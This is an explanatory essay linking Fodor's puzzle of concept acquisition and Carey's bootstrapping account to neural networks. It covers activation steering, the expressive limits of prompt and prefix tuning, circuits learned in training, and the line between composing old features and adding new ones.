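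Fodor also rejected the common view that having a concept consists in abilities such as sorting. In a 2005 talk that appears in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), he said that people sort things by thinking about them, and that they can think about things they cannot sort. In his view, passing tests of sorting, inference and combination can be evidence that a system has a concept, but having the concept does not consist in passing them.

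Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts without learning them, such as through surgery, a pill or a blow to the head, so he didn't conclude that every concept is innate. A review of *LOT 2* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him describing such acquisition as something "that our brain tissue just does".

Editing a network's weights is roughly equivalent to surgery, so even if Fodor's argument is sound, an editor could give a network a new primitive concept. Fodor would deny only that the network had learned it. His argument counts more against the idea that a network can gain concepts through training.

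### Learning without stating the answer first

Margolis and Laurence first answer the claim about combinations with the example of a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches the others, corrects her picture of the sequence several times, and then realises that she left out one move near the end. She now has all the evidence she needs, but she hasn't yet put the full sequence together. She forms the concept only after she has the evidence, so she didn't need the concept in order to test it.

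This answers the 2008 version but not the 1975 version, because the dancer built the new concept from old ones. She already had a concept for each move, and "followed by" to connect them.

Their example of a primitive concept is the concept of a zebra. Someone who meets zebras for the first time records their shape, stripes and way of moving, and attaches these to a new mental symbol. People also tend to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden nature, so the learner will stop calling an animal a zebra after finding out that it is a painted horse. The learner never states or tests a hypothesis about what makes something a zebra. The symbol can still refer to zebras if some of the learner's beliefs about them turn out to be false, so it isn't an abbreviation for "striped horse-like animal".

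Fodor objected that such a person learns a theory about zebras and acquires the concept as a result, but doesn't learn the concept itself. The ancient Greeks could think about stars even though they believed stars were holes in the heavens. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few lucky accidents don't show that learning is impossible in ordinary cases, just as penguins don't show that birds in general can't fly.

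Their reply rebuts the claim that all learning is hypothesis testing, but it is less clear that the learner gains a new distinction. The learner could already see stripes and recognise a horse's shape, and two species that matched on everything the learner recorded would get the same symbol. The new symbol gives the learner a place to store further information about the animals, which a list of stripes and shapes doesn't provide.

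Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, gives an example of learning without hypotheses. Indigo buntings, which migrate at night, learn as nestlings which part of the sky stays still while the rest rotates, and later use it as north. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky rotated around a different point, the birds later used that point as north, even though their brains held no list of possible norths to choose from.

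Gradient descent doesn't fit Fodor's first step either, because the training program doesn't specify what the finished network will compute. Rule and Piantadosi describe how Fodor's argument can be extended to this case. The extended argument is that the network's design fixes the possible weight settings, and training merely selects one.

Carey faced a similar objection from the philosopher Georges Rey, who counted a child as possessing any concept the child could eventually come to use. She considers this sense of "possess" harmless but empty, because it makes every concept anyone ever uses innate. By the same standard, a network with random weights already possesses every concept that training could give it. For teaching, what matters is what the network can do with its present weights.

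### Counting as a test case

Carey's main example of a new primitive is the idea of an exact number. According to her, infants can track up to three individual objects and estimate larger quantities, but their estimates can't distinguish 10 from 11. Neither ability lets them represent exactly 10. Toddlers also learn quantity words such as "some", but these don't express exact numbers either.

She proposes that children get there by a process called bootstrapping:

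1. A child memorises "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds, with no more meaning than "a, b, c, d". The words are placeholders.
2. Over many months, the child connects the first few words, one at a time, with sets of one, two, three and perhaps four things.
3. The child notices that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one thing to the set.
4. The child extends this pattern to the rest of the list, so that "eight" now means one more than "seven".

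American middle-class children can recite the list of number words soon after their second birthday, but they take another one and a half to two years to understand how counting works. The delay supports Carey's view that they are building something difficult, but it doesn't show that the parts were missing, because finding the right combination of existing parts could also take a long time.

In 2012, Piantadosi and colleagues published a computer model that learned to count solely by combining what it was given. They gave it exact concepts of one to four, the order of the number words, operations on sets, and recursion, which lets a rule refer to itself. After searching more than 11,000 hypotheses, the model found a rule that worked up to ten. The rule is to say "one" if a set has one member, and otherwise to remove a member, count the rest, and say the next number word.

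Whether counting is a new concept or a combination of old ones therefore depends on which logical tools children start with. Carey doubts that they can use anything like recursion to state hypotheses, but admits that there isn't enough evidence yet to know. If evidence showed that they could express arithmetic from the start, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count expands what they can express.

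A trained neologism resembles the placeholder in her account because both are new symbols that start without their intended meaning. But a child's brain can change while the child works out what "eight" means, whereas neologism learning keeps all the model's layers frozen.

### A direction that no later layer reads

Activations make the question of what a frozen system can express more precise. Suppose a layer produces three numbers, $h$, and the next layer reads only the first two:

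$$y = Rh, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For $h$ = (2, 1, 0), the output is (2, 1). A researcher now invents a concept, assigns it the unused direction $d$ = (0, 0, 1), and adds $5d$. The activations become (2, 1, 5), but the output is still (2, 1), because

$$R(h + 5d) = Rh + 5Rd \quad\text{and}\quad Rd = 0$$

Steering along $d$ doesn't change the output at any strength. Changing the last entry in the top row of $R$ to 0.4 makes the output (4, 1), so the new direction now has an effect. Steering along (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) would change the output without any weight edit, but only in ways the next layer could already use.

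In a real transformer, the residual stream carries the third number past this layer, so a later layer might read it. Most transformers also rescale the activations before each step. If the layer divides $h$ by its length, adding $5d$ lowers the two readings from 0.89 and 0.45 to 0.37 and 0.18. This weakens both existing features but still doesn't introduce a new one.

Nonlinear layers also make it harder to say which directions a layer reads. Suppose the next layer contains the unit

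$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_3 - 10)$$

and that on ordinary text $h_1$ stays between 0 and 5 while $h_3$ is always 0. The unit never responds, and tests on ordinary text would suggest that it does nothing. If a researcher adds 8 to $h_3$, the unit outputs 3 when $h_1$ is 5 and 0 when $h_1$ is 1. The frozen layer now responds to a difference it used to ignore, although the layer below already represented that difference.

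If two inputs produce exactly the same activations at every token in some layer, adding the same vectors to both sets of activations leaves them identical. Everything the later layers compute from them will then be identical too, however nonlinear those layers are. To separate the two inputs, the intervention has to act on an earlier layer or use information about the inputs from elsewhere.

### What a prompt can make a frozen model do

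A prompt enters at the bottom of the network, where different texts still have different embeddings, so this limit doesn't apply. The question is then what the frozen layers can do with the prompt. Researchers study this with soft prompts, which are trained vectors placed before the text's embeddings, and with prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors before the text at every attention layer.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved that both methods are strictly less expressive than training all the weights. The reason lies in how attention works. Each token divides its attention among the tokens it can see, and receives the average of their vectors, weighted by their shares. If $o_i$ is what token $i$ would normally receive, and a prefix with vector $v$ takes a share $\alpha_i$ of its attention, the token receives

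$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i v$$

If a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half of the total leaves 30% and 20%, so the ratio is still 3 to 2. The prefix can dilute what the token receives and push it in some direction, but it can't make the token attend more to the second word than the first. Petrov and colleagues concluded that these methods can't teach a task that requires new patterns of attention.

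The equation describes a single layer. The prefix's push also changes the vectors from which the next layer computes attention, so attention patterns there can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns significantly in language models, especially when the prefixes were longer, although the models still performed badly. A prefix that is short compared with the text gets little attention and has little influence.

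A year later, the same three researchers reached a much more optimistic result. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) goes further for written prompts, proving that there is a fixed-size transformer that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

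These results are compatible with the earlier limits because they concern what is possible with suitable weights. A Python interpreter can run any program without changing itself, and a transformer whose weights work like an interpreter can do the same with prompts. But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that such proofs have relied on transformers built for the purpose. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) adds that the 2024 proof doesn't show that training can find the required prefixes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) studies prompts for networks with random, untrained weights to try to avoid relying on specially chosen ones.

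There are clear negative results for particular frozen networks. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a small dataset that a frozen one-layer transformer can't memorise with any soft prompt, under some assumptions about the transformer's weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a more intuitive case, in which a model learns to predict the tosses of coins with random biases and then has to predict tosses of a coin that is one of two known types.

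Suppose one type lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. An ideal predictor for these coins never gives heads more than an 80% chance, however many heads it has seen. An ideal predictor for coins of any bias uses the formula

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\text{heads so far} + 1}{\text{tosses so far} + 2}$$

After ten heads in a row, this gives a 92% chance of heads on the next toss. A prompt made of extra tosses changes the starting counts, but a long enough run of heads will still push the prediction past 80%. In the experiments, soft prompts improved the model's predictions but did not overcome this limit. Changing the weights was more flexible because it could alter how the model updates its predictions.

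### What ordinary training does

Training must be able to create features, because networks start with random weights and end up with useful features. A clear example is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered in 2023. They had trained it to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock returns to 1 after 12.

The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 + 5 becomes 270° + 150° = 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, which points to 2. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

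$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

and it combines several circles of different frequencies to make the right answer stand out. It first memorised the sums in its training data, and only much later became accurate on sums it had never seen. The numbers entered the network as unrelated tokens, and nobody told it that they could form a circle. The circular features were therefore new to the network, even though a mathematician could build them from familiar parts.

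Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has many features and often reuses them. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how language models track entities, such as which object is in which box. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at this than the original model, so the researchers looked for the circuit responsible in each.

"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" found largely the same circuit before and after fine-tuning. The circuit tracks the position of the correct entity, so a model asked about the second box can look up the second object. With the fine-tuned models' weights, the original model's circuit did better than the whole original model. Most of the improvement came from handling the position information better. But the original model could already track entities to some extent, so this case can't show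 what fine-tuning does when there is no suitable circuit to improve.

The cipher that Riché and colleagues invented is a better test of that, since no prompt could make their model use it. Fine-tuning slowly taught the model some of the cipher, but nobody examined the model's features before and after, so it isn't known whether the model formed new features or found an unusual use for old ones. Venhoff and colleagues found that steering recovered much more of the gains from reinforcement learning than of those from distillation, which suggests that the answer depends on the kind of training.

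A simple calculation helps explain why fine-tuning tends to reuse features. A new feature needs one weight to write it into the activations and another to read it, and its effect on the output is the product of the two, $w_1 w_2$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other. A small step of gradient descent therefore changes the product in proportion to

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2$$

If both weights start at 0.01, this is 0.0002. If the network already writes an equally useful feature at strength 1, only the weight that reads it has to change, so the corresponding figure is 1 and the old feature's effect grows 5,000 times as fast. Training programs usually rescale the step for each weight, which would reduce the ratio to about 50 here. The old feature may still remove most of the error that would have strengthened the new one before the new one has much effect.

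If both weights are exactly zero, neither receives any gradient and the feature never forms. The unused third direction in the toy network is in this position if nothing writes to it either. An editor can avoid this problem by setting both weights by hand.

### Where the line between composing and adding falls

Whether a concept counts as a combination of old features depends on which ways of combining them are allowed. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of two features is present, and no weighted sum of the features can detect it with a single threshold $t$. Each feature alone would have to exceed the threshold, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. When neither is present, the sum is 0 and must not exceed the threshold, so $t$ can't be negative. But then $w_1 + w_2$ must also exceed $t$, so the detector wrongly responds when both features are present.

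Two ReLU units are enough to solve the problem:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The XOR of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. If only weighted sums count as combinations, teaching a network XOR adds a new concept. If any small circuit counts, it only combines features the network already has. If a circuit of any size counts, every visual concept is a combination of pixels, so by that definition no one has ever added a new concept to an image model.

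The choice of basic features matters as much. "Tree" is an addition for Peng and colleagues' imaginary network, which has only "sidewalktree", but not for a network that has learned to recognise trunks, branches and leaves separately. A trained network's basic features may also differ from the ones it started with. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), Carey criticises theories of human learning for assuming that the basic parts of adult concepts are the ones children begin with.

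The distinction between a new concept and a combination of old features becomes precise once an investigator specifies a layer, a set of features and the permitted operations. In the toy network, no change along the first two directions can produce a response to the third, but changing one weight can.

In large models, activations for two different texts are almost never exactly the same, so whether a model already represents a distinction is a matter of degree. A sufficiently powerful probe might find a faint difference between the activations for two types of chess position, even if no later layer uses that difference and it has no effect on the network's play. An edit that amplified the difference and connected it to the choice of move would use information already in the activations, but it would still give the network a new ability.

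Rule and Piantadosi make a related distinction for people. They think human thought can probably already express anything a computer could compute, so learning can't extend its range in principle. In practice, memory and time are limited, and a compact concept lets a person think things that would otherwise be far too long to work through. Before the dancer learned Maxwell's Rant, she could have spelled it out one move at a time, but she could hardly have planned an evening of dances that way.
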